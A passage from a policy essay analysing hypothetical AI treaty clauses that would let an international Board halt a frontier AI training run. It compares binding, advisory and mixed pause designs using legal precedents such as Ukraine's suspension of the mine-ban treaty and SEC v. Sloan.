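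A government under enough pressure may ignore such a rule. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty* explains that withdrawal takes six months, and that a state still in an armed conflict at the end of that time cannot leave. Ukraine could not leave quickly because it was at war with Russia, which had never joined the convention. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) records that Ukraine instead decided to suspend the convention from 17 July 2025.

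Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) objected that the convention permits withdrawal but does not mention suspension. The convention's parties later rejected the suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, but they could not force Ukraine to comply. An American government that believed it was racing a developer outside the AI treaty could do the same. Paragraph 8 would put it in breach, but the run would continue.

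The remaining option, paragraph 7, is too weak to stop the run because the developer already has its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest physical alternatives. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several parties keep approving them. Washington would probably refuse these measures because they would work without its cooperation.

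The developer could also win interim relief in an American court. Suppose a judge suspends the halt order on day 6. Paragraph 6 keeps the halt in force while the Review Panel works, but it does not bind the judge. The developer resumes with 57 days of training left. If an appeal court restores the order on day 40, 23 days of training remain. If the suspension lasts until day 63, the developer finishes the model. The United States would still be in breach. Paragraph 5 should therefore also require national law to limit such suspensions, although a constitutional claim might defeat that limit.

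If the Board used paragraph 6 carefully, a suspension would be less likely. Nauru Ocean Resources' case ran alongside Tonga Offshore Mining's in 2026. In its order in the Nauru case, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS found the seabed authority's promises of due process too general, because the authority had not answered the company's request for clarification and had left some deadlines unchanged. A judge has less reason to step in if the Board has already disclosed its results and answered the developer.

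Interim steps can also have wider effects than a judge intends. After the Chamber's president called for restraint in the two seabed cases, the authority's technical commission was advised to stop considering an extension of Nauru Ocean Resources' contract, which was due to expire in about three weeks.

### An advisory version

An advisory treaty could keep paragraph 1 and the developer's right to see the results, and replace the rest with three paragraphs:

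1. "The Board shall publish each finding and its evidence within 24 hours, but may withhold test questions."
2. "Within five days of publication, each Party concerned shall halt the run or publish its reasons for allowing it to continue, with its own test evidence."
3. "A Party may, under its own law, refuse chips, computing services or market access to a developer that continues a run after a finding. No other Party shall treat this as a breach of a trade agreement."

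The finding is the same, but the United States has to explain itself rather than stop the run. Scher and colleagues likewise allow five days for clarifying a complaint. They based their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten. Without the promise about trade agreements, a government that shut out one developer might face a WTO complaint.

If the President has no power to halt the run, the United States can lawfully reply by day 6 that it wants the run to stop but cannot order it. This reply breaches no duty, so the United States faces no penalty under the treaty. Other countries can still act against the developer through their own companies. The EU, for example, could forbid European data centres to host the run, but only if it had passed the necessary law before day 0. The advisory version therefore still depends on national legislation, though in countries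 other than the United States.

A leading state has little reason to object or withdraw, because it can publish a refusal instead. The United States might refuse, citing Chinese competition, and the developer would then finish on day 60. But the United States would stay in the treaty, and the Board might keep its access to American models, which would help with the next finding. The United States could not veto European market conditions, though it could answer them with tariffs.

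The developer's lawyers would have no halt order to challenge. They might ask EU judges to suspend a ban on selling the model, but that ban costs the developer nothing until the model is finished, so the judges have about two months to decide. Delay in court therefore helps the developer much less than under the binding clause. However, the training run ends on day 60 whoever wins.

### A short pause that binds

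A mixed version could make a short pause binding and a longer one advisory until governments confirm it: "The run shall halt for 21 days. The Board may recommend a further 90 days, which become binding once the Council, including each Party concerned, confirms them."

The run would stop on day 3. Without confirmation, the developer could lawfully resume on day 24 and would finish on day 81. The United States could not block the first three weeks of the halt but could veto the rest, so it would probably find this version easier to join than the full clause. Three weeks would give the Review Panel time to check the finding and governments some time to bargain. The United States would still need a halt law, and a judge could still suspend the order, although a developer might not think a three-week pause worth a lawsuit.

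The Board could misuse this power by ordering one short pause after another, perhaps under pressure from a state whose own developers were behind. Four pauses in a row would last 84 days. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, competitors' models could handle tasks about 60 per cent longer by the end of that time.

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission did something similar with the shares of Canadian Javelin. It could suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days without a hearing, and it issued 37 consecutive orders that kept the company's shares suspended from April 1975 to May 1976. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares, argued his own case and won. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that ten days was the limit for any single set of circumstances, even if the regulator reconsidered the need for a suspension each time. Each order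 expired before a court could review it, and the ruling came two years after the last one ended.

An AI treaty could copy that rule and allow one pause for each set of facts, but a model keeps changing as it trains. Suppose it completed 52 of 100 research tasks at the time of the finding, and completes 70 three weeks after training resumes. If the higher score counts as a new fact, the Board can pause the run every time the score rises. If it doesn't, the Board can't order another pause even as the capability that made the model dangerous keeps improving.

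The pause may also lapse, since the United States only has to withhold its vote until day 24. The treaty could instead have the longer halt continue unless the Council votes to end it, but the United States would then lose the veto that made the mixed version easier to join.
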